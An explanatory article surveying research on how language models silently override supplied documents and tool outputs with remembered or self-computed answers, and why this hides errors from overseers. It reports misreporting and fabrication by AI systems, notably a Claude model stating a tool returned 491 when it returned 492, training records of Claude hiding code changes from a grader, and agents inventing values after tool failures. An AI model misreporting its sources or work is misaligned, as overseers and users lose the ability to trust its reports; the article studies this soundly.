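# How language models override the documents they are given, and what this hides from oversight

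## Two sources of an answer: what the model was given and what it remembers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and much of their work is reporting on material they are given, such as a contract to summarize, a help page to answer from, or the output of a software test. The model can draw on both this material and what it learned in training. When the two disagree, the model sometimes answers from training, and the answer reads just like a report of the document.

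Suppose a company gives its website chatbot the company's refund policy, which allows customers 14 days. A customer asks how long the refund window is, and the model answers 30 days, because most of the policies it saw in training had a 30-day window. The customer cannot tell from the answer that the number didn't come from the company's policy.

### Context and parametric memory

The *context* is everything supplied to the model for the task: instructions, documents, search results, and the output of tools (other programs that the model can call). In the refund case, it holds the company's instructions to the chatbot, the policy and the customer's question. The *source* is the particular document, record or tool output in the context that the answer should report or rest on, here the policy. A two-page refund policy may be a tiny part of the context. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation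 page for a model released on September 1, 2026, gives a context limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or roughly 555,000 words.

*Parametric memory* is what the model learned in training. Training runs a vast body of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its predictions. Augenstein (2025), in the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls the knowledge encoded in these weights parametric knowledge. A model trained on many refund policies gives "30" a high probability in sentences about refund windows, rather than storing the number in a table of facts. This makes a wrong or outdated fact hard to correct. Retraining is expensive, and Augenstein warns that techniques for editing single facts can unintentionally change others.

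Parametric memory also ends at a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's documentation gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1. Such dates are approximate. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, the same documentation gives a "reliable" cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the training data runs to July 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers become unreliable, and a model may have picked up information from a few months past the stated date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly one for each stage of training. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable, since some models give a date that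 is too early.

If the company shortened its window from 30 days to 14 after the cutoff, the model can learn of the change only from the context. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, is the usual way of getting it there: the system fetches documents relevant to the question and places them in the context before the model answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who connected a language model to 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. One component, the retriever, scores each passage *z* by how well it matches the question *x*. A second component, the generator, computes the probability of an answer *y* from the question and the passage together. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer is then a sum over the best-matching passages:

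$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's score for the passage, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer. The symbol θ stands for the generator's weights, which Lewis and colleagues call its parametric memory. The second factor therefore depends on both the passage and the memory, and nothing in the formula requires the generator to follow the passage. Most current systems skip the sum and paste the retrieved text into the prompt, but their answers still depend on both the text and the weights, and nothing requires the model to follow the text.

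Combining retrieved text with memory is often useful. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote a quiz question about Hemingway, it seems to have relied on a retrieved passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on memory to finish it. On one set of questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. The system produced those answers from memory, which is an ability worth keeping.

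The problem starts when the context gives one answer and the model's parametric memory gives another, which is called a *context-memory conflict*. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from two other kinds of conflict. Two documents in the context may conflict, as when the chatbot retrieves one policy with a 14-day window and another with a 21-day window. The model's memory may also be inconsistent, so that without a document, the model answers 30 days to one wording of the question and 14 to another.

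Whether the model should rely on the document or its memory depends on the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) distinguishes tasks that call for the supplied text alone, tasks that call for the model's own knowledge, and tasks that need both. Supplied documents can be wrong, but a customer who asks about a company's refund window wants the number in that company's policy.

An *override* occurs when the model replaces the document's content with its own version. Some papers use "context override" for the reverse, where the document prevails over memory, so it helps to specify which one prevailed. In the refund example, memory prevails, and the override is *silent* because the answer does not disclose it. In a *disclosed* override, the answer would state that the policy gives 14 days but most companies allow 30, and that the copy of the policy may be worth checking.

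### Faithful answers and true answers

*Faithfulness* is agreement between an output and the supplied source, whether or not the source is true. *Factuality* is agreement between an output and the world. *Grounding* is the requirement that the supplied source support each claim in an answer. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes faithfulness from factuality, but notes that some researchers take the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing.

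A company's policy normally decides its refund window, so asking what the policy says is nearly the same as asking what the refund window is. The two questions differ when the chatbot's copy of the policy may be out of date. In every cell of the table below, the copy gives a refund window of 14 days.

| | True: matches what the company does | False: does not match what the company does |
|---|---|---|
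| **Faithful: matches the copy** | The company allows 14 days. The model answers 14. | The company has moved to 30 days. The model answers 14. |
| **Unfaithful: contradicts the copy** | The company has moved to 30 days. The model answers 30. | The company allows 14 days. The model answers 30. |

In the lower left cell, the answer is true but unfaithful. The customer gets the right number, but the model had no information about the change. It gave the number that most companies use, and would have given the same number if the company still allowed 14 days. The correct answer also hides the fact that the chatbot was given an old copy.

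Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, named this kind of answer "harmful factuality hallucination". In their example, a student writes that Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a model asked to summarize the student's work describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is correct about Confucius but misreports what the student wrote, so a teacher who reads only the summary will give credit for knowledge the student does not have.

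Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, draw the same distinction with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They count this as a hallucination, although Paris is correct. In the opposite case, a model with no document and training data ending in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that was false, but they do not count it as a hallucination, because it agrees with the model's training data, the only source it had.

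*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), an early paper to distinguish faithful text from factual text, argues that a summary may include background knowledge if the result is factual. The paper studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, one of which correctly supplied the year, 2016, for a London mayoral election that the article had left undated. This is a reasonable defence of additions, because the reader gains a date and loses nothing that was in the article. It does not apply to the refund policy, where the model replaces the document's 14 with its own 30.

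People use "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, so the word is a poor guide to which one occurred. As a result, according to *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), some tests meant to measure whether answers are true take their labels from a check against a reference text. Those labels tend to mark true details that the text doesn't contain as hallucinations.

### Errors that resemble an override

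A model may invent a fact that the source does not mention. Suppose the policy does not cover return postage, but the model tells the customer that the company pays it. A reader who checks the policy will find nothing about postage, but will find a refund window different from the one the model gave. The model should say that the policy does not cover postage, and should give the refund window as 14 days.

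The technical terms obscure this difference. Researchers divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they define these terms differently, so the same override can carry either label. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one summary renamed the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel". They call this error extrinsic because the name came from outside the article. Li and colleagues call a replaced fact intrinsic because it contradicts the source. Bang and colleagues decide whether a hallucination is extrinsic by comparing it with the training data.

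Misreading is harder to tell from an override, because the output can be identical. If the policy allows 14 days for refunds and 30 days for exchanges, a model that answers 30 to a question about refunds may have ignored the policy or read the wrong line. A *counterfactual document*, a test document deliberately altered to contradict what the model remembers, can separate the two. If the exchange period is changed to 45 days, a model that reads the wrong line will answer 45, while a model that answers from memory will still answer 30. Misreadings need not involve numbers. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which looked at models answering questions from documents for journalists, found that most errors did not involve invented names or figures. More typically, the model restated an opinion the document attributed to somebody as a general fact.

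The last of these look-alikes concerns *written reasoning*, the working that many current models write out before they answer. This text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model might write that it found a 30-day window in the policy when the number came from memory. Researchers also use "faithfulness" for the match between a model's written reasoning and its computation, which is separate from whether the answer matches the source. A model can correctly answer 14 days, based on the policy, and still give a false account of how it got there. It can also override the policy and write in its reasoning that 30 days is more usual, but the override is still silent if the answer gives 30 days without comment.

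### Reports as evidence

A wrong refund window inconveniences one customer. An error matters more when the reader is using the model's answer to check on something. *Oversight* here means people or programs judging a system, or the records it handles, by reading what a model reports. For example, a manager might have a model summarize the week's complaints, or an auditor might ask a model whether a set of invoices matches the contract. The reader may also be a *monitor*, a person or another model that checks a model's outputs or actions. A model that scores outputs is a *judge*.

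AI companies oversee their own systems in this way. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with its model Claude, which another AI model reviewed for misleading behaviour. In a different test, Anthropic took records of training sessions in which Claude had changed code and hidden the changes from an automated grader, and asked Claude to summarize the work without asking about the changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time. Anthropic could calculate that percentage because it knew what the records contained. An overseer who receives only the summary has to rely on it reflecting the record.

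A report is evidence about its source only if changing the source would have changed the report. The questions are when a language model's reports meet this condition, and whether the people and programs that rely on them can tell when they do not.

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues directly tested whether changing a model's source changes its answers, though their aim was to show that their system was easy to update. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one, first using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then a 2018 copy. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The weights stayed the same, so the change in the answers came from the source. The model was small by present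 standards and trained specifically to answer with retrieved passages, so other models may not behave the same way.

The refund chatbot fails the condition if it answers 30 days whatever the policy contains. The reader then learns nothing about the policy from its answer, even at a company whose window is 30 days. A partial failure is harder to interpret. Suppose the model reports the policy's number nine times in ten and otherwise answers 30 from memory, and the reader starts out thinking that 14 and 30 are equally likely. If the model answers 14, the policy must give 14. An answer of 30 is ten times as likely under a 30-day policy as under a 14-day one, so there is still about one chance in eleven that the policy gives 14. The reader can calculate this only by knowing how often the model answers from memory, which can't be learned from the answer itself.

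## How a silent correction hides an error in the source

### A tool that returned 492

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026. In one test, the model called a tool to solve a mathematical problem. The right answer was 491, but Anthropic had set up the test so that the tool returned 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

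The model gave the user the right answer but misreported what the tool had returned. Anthropic's automated audits found that when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model typically claimed that the tool had returned the expected one.

Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive, because an early analysis had found internal features related to bugs and deception. A *feature* is a pattern in the model's internal activity that tends to appear with a particular concept. To find out where 491 came from, Anthropic computed an *attribution graph*, which traces how features influence one another and the output. The graph showed two competing paths. In one, the model read the tool's result, and a feature for "ends in 92" pushed the answer towards 492. The other began before the tool call, when the model worked out the answer while reading the user's description of the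 program. A feature for "ends in 91" represented that earlier result, which outweighed the tool's output when the model wrote its report.

Features linked to deception became active only after the model had written 491, so they cannot have produced it. Anthropic concluded that the substitution came from the model attending to its earlier calculation, not from an intention to deceive. It also concluded that the model then recognized the mismatch and represented its own report as misleading. Part of the evidence for that recognition came from an *activation oracle*, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words, which described the assistant at that point as attempting "a subtly wrong answer". Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message, and one result was "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Both are weaker evidence than the timing of the features,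 because the oracle's descriptions are themselves a model's output and people also ask "are you sure?" about accurate reports. If Anthropic is right, the model had the information it needed to correct its report, but the user never saw that information.

The model computed the number 491 from the description of the program, which was in the context along with the tool's output, rather than recalling it from parametric memory. The override therefore involved no context-memory conflict. A model can override a source this way even on a problem that appears nowhere in its training data, as long as it can work out an answer for itself.

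Where the number came from doesn't matter to someone who needs to know whether the tool works. Suppose a developer runs this session as a check. The report makes the tool appear to work, so the developer leaves the fault in place. If the tool later returns a wrong result for a problem the model can't solve unaided, the model has nothing to substitute and may pass the error on.

Experiments with faulty tools suggest this is a real danger. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, studied agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools. The agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so 58.8% probably overstates how often they noticed the bad value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise found that agents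 reported a failure honestly when the tool's response signalled it. Across the prompts tested, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, mostly when the response did not state that the tool had failed.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, put four agents through 2,100 runs with deliberately broken tools, and between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. Typically the agent had accepted the faulty data immediately and built on it. Anyone who checks such an answer against the truth will find the mistake and may trace it back to the tool. The answer 491 is correct, so it passes that check, and the fault can be found only by comparing the report with what the tool returned.

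### Planted errors in Wikipedia texts

Models also silently correct errors in documents. Li and colleagues, who described the summary that corrected a student's mistake about Confucius, measured how often this happens by planting errors in 1,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia texts. They used two methods to alter *entities*, such as the names of people, places and organizations.

Their "soft" method works with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. Words with related meanings have similar embeddings. The method takes the embedding *v* of a name, adds random noise δ scaled by a factor α, and substitutes the word *w* whose own embedding lies closest to the result:

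$$\hat{v} = v + \alpha\,\delta, \quad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \hat{e} = \arg\max_{w}\ \cos\big(\hat{v}, \mathrm{Embed}(w)\big)$$

With α at its usual setting of 0.1, "Einstein" might become "Bohr". In the "hard" method, GPT-4o must choose a substitute of the same type and similar length that isn't a synonym, so "Albert Einstein" might become "Isaac Newton".

Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then summarized the altered texts, rephrased them, and answered questions about them. The instruction for summaries was just "Summarize the given text", with no guidance on handling mistakes. Li and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered text, so that a later change in the answer would come from the planted error.

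For summaries and rephrasings, a program searched each output for the planted name and the true one. If the text has Bohr in place of Einstein, an output that contains only Bohr is faithful, and one that contains only Einstein is what Li and colleagues count as harmful factuality. An output may also contain both names or neither. The table gives the results for summaries of softly altered texts. The last column, calculated from their figures, excludes names that a summary did not mention in either form.

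| Model | True name only | Planted name only | Both | Neither | True name only, as a share of names mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 10.01% | 0.93% | 81.41% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 10.57% | 1.36% | 82.19% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 10.66% | 0.65% | 83.34% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 11.42% | 0.52% | 85.25% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.78% | 17.95% | 1.10% | 76.17% | 20% |
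| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.88% | 29.70% | 0.91% | 67.51% | 6% |

GPT-4o restored the true name in about 5% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in about half as many. These rates are low partly because a summary leaves most names out. When GPT-4o's summary did mention an altered entity, it gave the true name and not the altered one about a third of the time. This higher rate is the relevant one for someone reading the summary to find mistakes in the text.

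Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more often, presumably because they know more. GPT-4o does correct more often than GPT-4o-mini, and the larger Llama model more often than the smaller one. But o4-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, has the highest correction rate, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

A name's position in the text seems mainly to affect whether the name reaches the output at all. In its summaries, GPT-4o restored 11.81% of the altered names from the first quarter of a text, 2.35% of those from the middle half and 0.97% of those from the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to the beginning of a text, or that Wikipedia articles put their central facts there. Most of the difference disappears when unmentioned names are left out, because summaries rarely mention anything from the end of an article.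 Among names that the summary did mention, the shares are 41%, 31% and 21%. In the rephrasing task, where the model has to go through the whole text, they are 22%, 24% and 21%. The names most exposed to silent correction are therefore those central enough to appear in a summary. When Li and colleagues altered only such names, GPT-4o restored 20.51% of them.

The rate also depends on the kind of error. In summaries, GPT-4o's rate was 5.35% with the soft method and 2.11%, or about one in ten of the names mentioned, with the hard method. The soft method replaces even a long name with a single word, so some of its errors may look like garbled text, which a model would naturally correct. If so, the lower figure is a better guide to errors that a human writer might make, such as naming the wrong physicist. When the soft method's noise level, α, went from 0.1 to 0.3, GPT-4.1's rate rose only from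 5.88% to 6.25%, which could easily be chance.

Few of these corrections can have been open. An output that contains both names may disclose the correction, as in "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest mountain in the world", or it may just confuse the two. Even if every such output were an open correction, GPT-4o's summaries would contain eight corrections that omit the planted name for each one that includes it. However, the program's rule is crude. A summary noting that the text misidentifies the highest mountain, which is Everest, would count as harmful factuality even though it tells the reader about the mistake.

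Models went against the text much more often when answering questions. In one version, GPT-4o was told to answer from the supplied text and had to choose between the true name and the planted one. It chose the planted name 67% of the time with hard errors and 54% with soft ones, so it went against the text in a third to nearly half of cases. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because GPT-4.1 wrote the questions from the original article. For example, a question about who developed the theory of relativity points to Einstein whatever the altered text says.

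All these models are now old; GPT-4o dates from 2024. They had also very likely seen the Wikipedia articles in training, which gave them strong memories to use instead of the given text. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved the rate, so some of the behaviour depends on how the task was worded.

### Newer tests

The closest recent test found much less correction. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts and asked for one or a few sentences stating them. Some facts were true, some invented, and some counterfactual, with names or dates swapped for others of the same type. A judge model scored each output for faithfulness from 1 to 5. On average, outputs based on counterfactual facts scored only 0.05 of a point lower than those based on true ones.

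An average this close to zero could still hide some overrides. If one output in twenty lost a full point because the model had restored a true date, the average would fall by 0.05. But Kochelka and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. The judge found a wrong or substituted entity in 0.7% of the largest models' outputs for inputs those models had separately classified as counterfactual, and in 0.6% for inputs they had classified as true. So these models seldom replaced a fact, even in inputs they had classified as counterfactual.

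The test differs from Li and colleagues' in ways that make correction less likely. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts and preserve every value exactly, and the facts came from Czech and Slovak local knowledge. Even the best model labelled only 54% of inputs correctly as true, invented or counterfactual, so the models often had no firm memory to compare with the input. When they did, they could still override it. Llama 4 Scout, given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, wrote the historical date, 1620. Current models probably seldom correct short, unfamiliar facts that they are told to copy. The experiment does not settle whether they correct familiar facts in long documents less often than GPT-4o did.

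Models also pass on errors that they could have corrected. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented 300 false claims to eight models. Each model saw each claim once on its own and once inside a routine request, such as a writing task with a required format and a hint to leave out extra commentary. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared on their own, but only 10.0% when they appeared inside a request. Depending on the model, 19% to 90% of the claims it had corrected in isolation went uncorrected in the routine request. Tests on a smaller model suggest that it still registered the error internally.

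This limits how much of the problem is due to silent correction. Many errors in a source will reach the reader of a summary unchanged and unflagged. That is also a failure, but a knowledgeable reader can still find the error, whereas a silent correction leaves nothing wrong in the summary for them to notice.

### What a reviewer sees

An invented example shows what happens when a model repairs some errors and introduces others. A company keeps 1,000 supplier records, each naming the supplier's director. Twenty of the names are wrong. A model copies the records into a report, and a reviewer checks every name in the report by phoning the supplier.

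The model silently corrects six of the wrong names, because it learned the right ones in training. Four other suppliers have recently appointed new directors, and the model replaces the new directors' names, which were correct, with the old ones.

| | Company's records | Model's report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names | 980 (98.0%) | 982 (98.2%) |
| Wrong names | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong names that are in the records | 20 | 14 |
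| Wrong names that the model introduced | 0 | 4 |

The report is more accurate than the records, but it is worse evidence of what the records contain. The reviewer can find only 14 of the 20 errors in the records, and will also see four that the records don't contain. Even if the company fixes everything on the reviewer's list, six wrong names will remain in its database, and any program that reads the database directly will keep using them.

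Accuracy is a poor measure of this damage because repairs and new errors cancel out. If the model repairs *r* wrong entries and spoils *c* correct ones among *N* records, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{r - c}{N} = \frac{6 - 4}{1000} = 0.2\ \text{percentage points},$$

while the number of entries on which the report contradicts the records is *r* + *c* = 10. A model that repaired 50 names and spoiled 50 would leave accuracy exactly where it was, with 100 entries changed.

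The four spoiled names are easier to discover than the six repairs. When somebody goes to correct a spoiled name in the database, they find the right name already there and realize that the report is not a copy. When a reviewer checks a repaired name by calling the supplier, they hear the same name that is in the report and move on. An override that makes the answer right therefore confirms the reader's trust in both the source and the model.

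The hidden errors will also be a biased sample, because a model can repair only what it remembers or can work out. In this example, it would tend to repair the entries for well-known companies. The reviewer might conclude that the company keeps those records carefully and makes mistakes only with small suppliers. If all twenty errors came from the same faulty import, the six hidden ones might have made that obvious.

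### Whether a correct answer can do harm

For many questions, a correct answer harms nobody, even if it silently departs from the source. If someone asks a chatbot for the height of Mount Everest and its search turns up a page with a misprint, they are better off with the true height than with a faithful copy of the misprint. They want the height, and the page is only a means of getting it. A note about the misprint would be useful to the page's owner, but the reader loses little without it.

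The objection fails when the reader wants to know what is in the record. Suppose a doctor means to prescribe the usual dose of 5 mg, but the hospital chart lists 50 mg. A model summarizing the chart writes 5 mg. The doctor reads the summary and approves the dose, while a nurse working from the chart gives 50 mg, which harms the patient. The correction hid the error from the doctor, who could have caught it if the summary had repeated it.

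When a model replaces a recorded value with the expected one, it can remove the information the reader was looking for. A programmer who asks what value a program printed usually already knows what it should have printed, and needs the actual value to see the difference. An auditor checks invoices for departures from the contract, so an answer that gives the contract amount instead of the invoiced amount hides the discrepancy. A lawyer may need the mistaken date in a signed agreement because the parties are disputing it.

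*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the University of California, Irvine, in which one model transcribes a student's handwriting and a model then grades the transcription. One student had written 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1-mini copied the mistake on two of three runs, but on the third it wrote 3 + 2 = 5. A grader working only from that third transcription cannot know that the student made an arithmetic error. The model stopped correcting this example once the researchers told it not to fix mistakes, and they reported such corrections in under 2% of samples overall. The teaching assistants' scores remained the official ones.

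The same tendency also made the model good at reading handwriting. On a difficult set of 171 solutions, GPT-4.1-mini produced acceptable transcriptions for 84%, against 55% for Mathpix, a program that transcribes more literally. In one solution, the model supplied parentheses that the student had left out but clearly intended, which saved the student from unfairly losing a point. Yu and colleagues reasonably count this as a success. But the model used the surrounding mathematics to decide what the student must have meant, which is also how it changes a 6 to a 5. A grader wants the model to resolve unclear handwriting without correcting clear mistakes, and the two can be hard to tell apart on a messy page.

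A model can replace an error with the correct answer without working it out if the solution is in the prompt. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe and grade photographed work in a single step, with prompts that could include a reference solution. The models occasionally transcribed text that the student had not written, sometimes resembling the reference solution, and this raised the student's score. It happened most often with blurry or rotated photographs. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model, agreeing with human graders on 95% of individual marking criteria. Transcription failures, which include ordinary misreadings as well as invented answers, accounted for 87% of its errors. As with the tool that returned 492, the substituted answer could have come from elsewhere in the context, so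 checking only for conflicts with what a model remembers would miss it.

Archivists have the same problem with spelling. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that models transcribing historical Uruguayan documents corrected some of the original misspellings and left others. One Qwen model corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees", but kept "permamentes". This doesn't matter to a reader interested only in what the document is about, but a historian studying how its author wrote cannot use the transcription, because a correctly spelled word may be the author's or the model's. If the model corrected every misspelling, the historian would at least know how the transcription differed from the original. The older program DocTR made no such corrections, but it misread other words, so a literal approach does not guarantee a faithful copy.

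Using a language model to clean up a transcription can also take it further from the original. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), every system that added this step did worse overall than the same system without it. The score treated every departure from the original text as an error, including modernized spelling and punctuation. A reader who wanted a readable modern edition might have preferred some of those changes. But the models also added commentary and made new mistakes, which would be unwelcome both to that reader and to one who wanted the exact text.

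The same document can serve both purposes, and the request often does not show which one the reader has in mind. "Summarize this chart" might come from a doctor who needs the right dose to decide on treatment, or from an investigator asking how a patient received the wrong one. The doctor also needs to know what the chart says, because other people will act on it. A summary stating that the chart gives 50 mg and that the usual dose is 5 mg would serve both readers.

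## When models override a source, and how often

If a company's policy allows 30 days for refunds and its chatbot answers 30 days, the answer alone does not show whether the model used the policy or relied on memory. Researchers test this with counterfactual documents, which contradict what the model learned in training.

### The conflict experiment

Most studies follow the same steps, with variations:

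1. Ask the model a question without any document and record the answer. Asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, it will probably answer Germany.
2. Make a document that contradicts this answer. The simplest way is to take a true passage and replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout.
3. Put the document in front of the question and ask again.
4. Classify the reply. The model may keep the remembered answer (Germany), follow the document (Taiwan), or do neither, for example by naming a third country.

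The example comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They summarized their results with the *memorization ratio*, which many later studies also use:

$$M_R = \frac{\text{replies that keep the remembered answer}}{\text{replies that keep it} + \text{replies that follow the document}}$$

If a model keeps its answer in 30 replies out of 100, follows the document in 60 and does neither in 10, the ratio is 30 / (30 + 60), or 33%.

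The ratio leaves out the ten replies that did neither. A model that kept its answer three times, followed the document six times and wrote nonsense the other 91 times would also score 33%. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may also reflect ignorance rather than attention to the document, because a model that never knew the original answer can't return it. Studies can guard against this by first asking the question without a document, but not all do.

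Nor does the ratio record disclosure. Unless a study checks for this separately, its override rate combines silent and disclosed overrides.

### Two studies that seemed to disagree

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a family of language models from Google. They trained the models further on Natural Questions, a large set of questions from real people, with one retrieved passage for each question. They then replaced the answer in each correct passage with another of the same type, such as one person with another or one date with another.

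The memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The models seldom gave the planted answer more than half the time, and many of their replies matched neither answer. A model trained on questions about news articles did much worse, keeping the original answer in up to 75% of replies.

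Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, without first checking whether it could answer them with no document. The model may have found those answers just by reading and had none to remember, so the 1.5% is weak evidence of careful reading. The higher ratios come from questions or answers that the model had seen in training.

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, a set of questions without giving them any evidence, and had each model write a short background passage for its answer. They then picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate program checked that every passage supported its answer. Finally, they gave each model its own passage as evidence and dropped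 the question if the model changed its answer, since its memory was evidently not firm.

Later papers often say that models followed the document 96% of the time, but that figure fits only ChatGPT, on questions about named people, places and works, when it saw two passages against its remembered answer and none in favour. ChatGPT kept its remembered answer 3.7% of the time (its memorization ratio), compared with 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM2. On true-or-false questions that required several steps of reasoning, Vicuna-7B, a small open model, kept its answer 44.9% of the time. Most of the models followed most of the contrary evidence, but 96% is near the top of the range.

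Xie and colleagues also tried name-swapping on the same models, which tended to keep their remembered answers. One altered passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still gave the capital as Washington D.C. The swap had changed the city's name but left a monument that pointed to the original answer. A passage written from scratch has no such leftovers. ChatGPT wrote one that made Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a listing on the government's website. Since the models and questions were the same, the way the document was written probably explains most of the difference.

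More recent tests show a smaller difference in the same direction. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) compared the two kinds of document on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The model gave the remembered answer a higher probability than the document's in 12% of the name-swapped cases and 2% of the cases with fluent passages, which came from Xie and colleagues' collection. *Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. Every model became more likely to give the document's answer, by between 1 and 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

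Extra text can have this effect even when it is irrelevant. In Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of replies that followed the sentence from 29% to 93%. The same filler had inconsistent effects in newer models, and lowered the share by as much as 39 points in some. The fluent passage raised the share in all of them, so its content seems to matter, but length may account for part of the effect in some models.

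*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two studies to the coherence of the documents and puts the gap at 49 points. That figure is too high because it subtracts the rate at which models kept the remembered answer (47%, credited to Longpre and colleagues) from the rate at which they followed the document (96%). If 47% of replies kept the remembered answer, at most 53% followed the document, and the gap in following is 43 points. The 47% is also hard to match to Longpre and colleagues' own results, which range from 1.5% to over 50% depending on the questions and the size of the model. Coherence explains much of the disagreement, but training probably explains some of it too, because Longpre and colleagues, unlike Xie and colleagues, had trained their models on many of the questions they then asked.

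### How often current models keep their own answers

Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered the question, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of replies that followed the false sentence.

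| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had already answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, all five did so essentially every time. Jeripity Venkata calls the three situations "regimes" and argues that the outcome depends on the document's quality when only the document is available, on how well the model knows the fact when its own answer is also available, and on the instruction when the prompt names the source to use. The experiment supports the claims about memory and instructions, but it did not vary the document's quality, so that claim rests on the earlier studies.

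The models almost always accepted a bare sentence, which helps explain why they resisted passages with swapped names. One sentence with no supporting detail is hardly persuasive, but it also contains nothing that points back to the original answer. The models seem to have resisted the swapped passages because leftover details still pointed to that answer, not because the passages were unpersuasive.

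An earlier answer matters most when it appears in the conversation as the model's own words. When GPT-5.5 was only told "You said" followed by its answer, it still followed the false sentence 98% of the time. A chatbot that answers from memory and then looks up the document may therefore be more likely to override it than one that looks it up first. DeepSeek V3's 53% should be read with some caution, because about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer.

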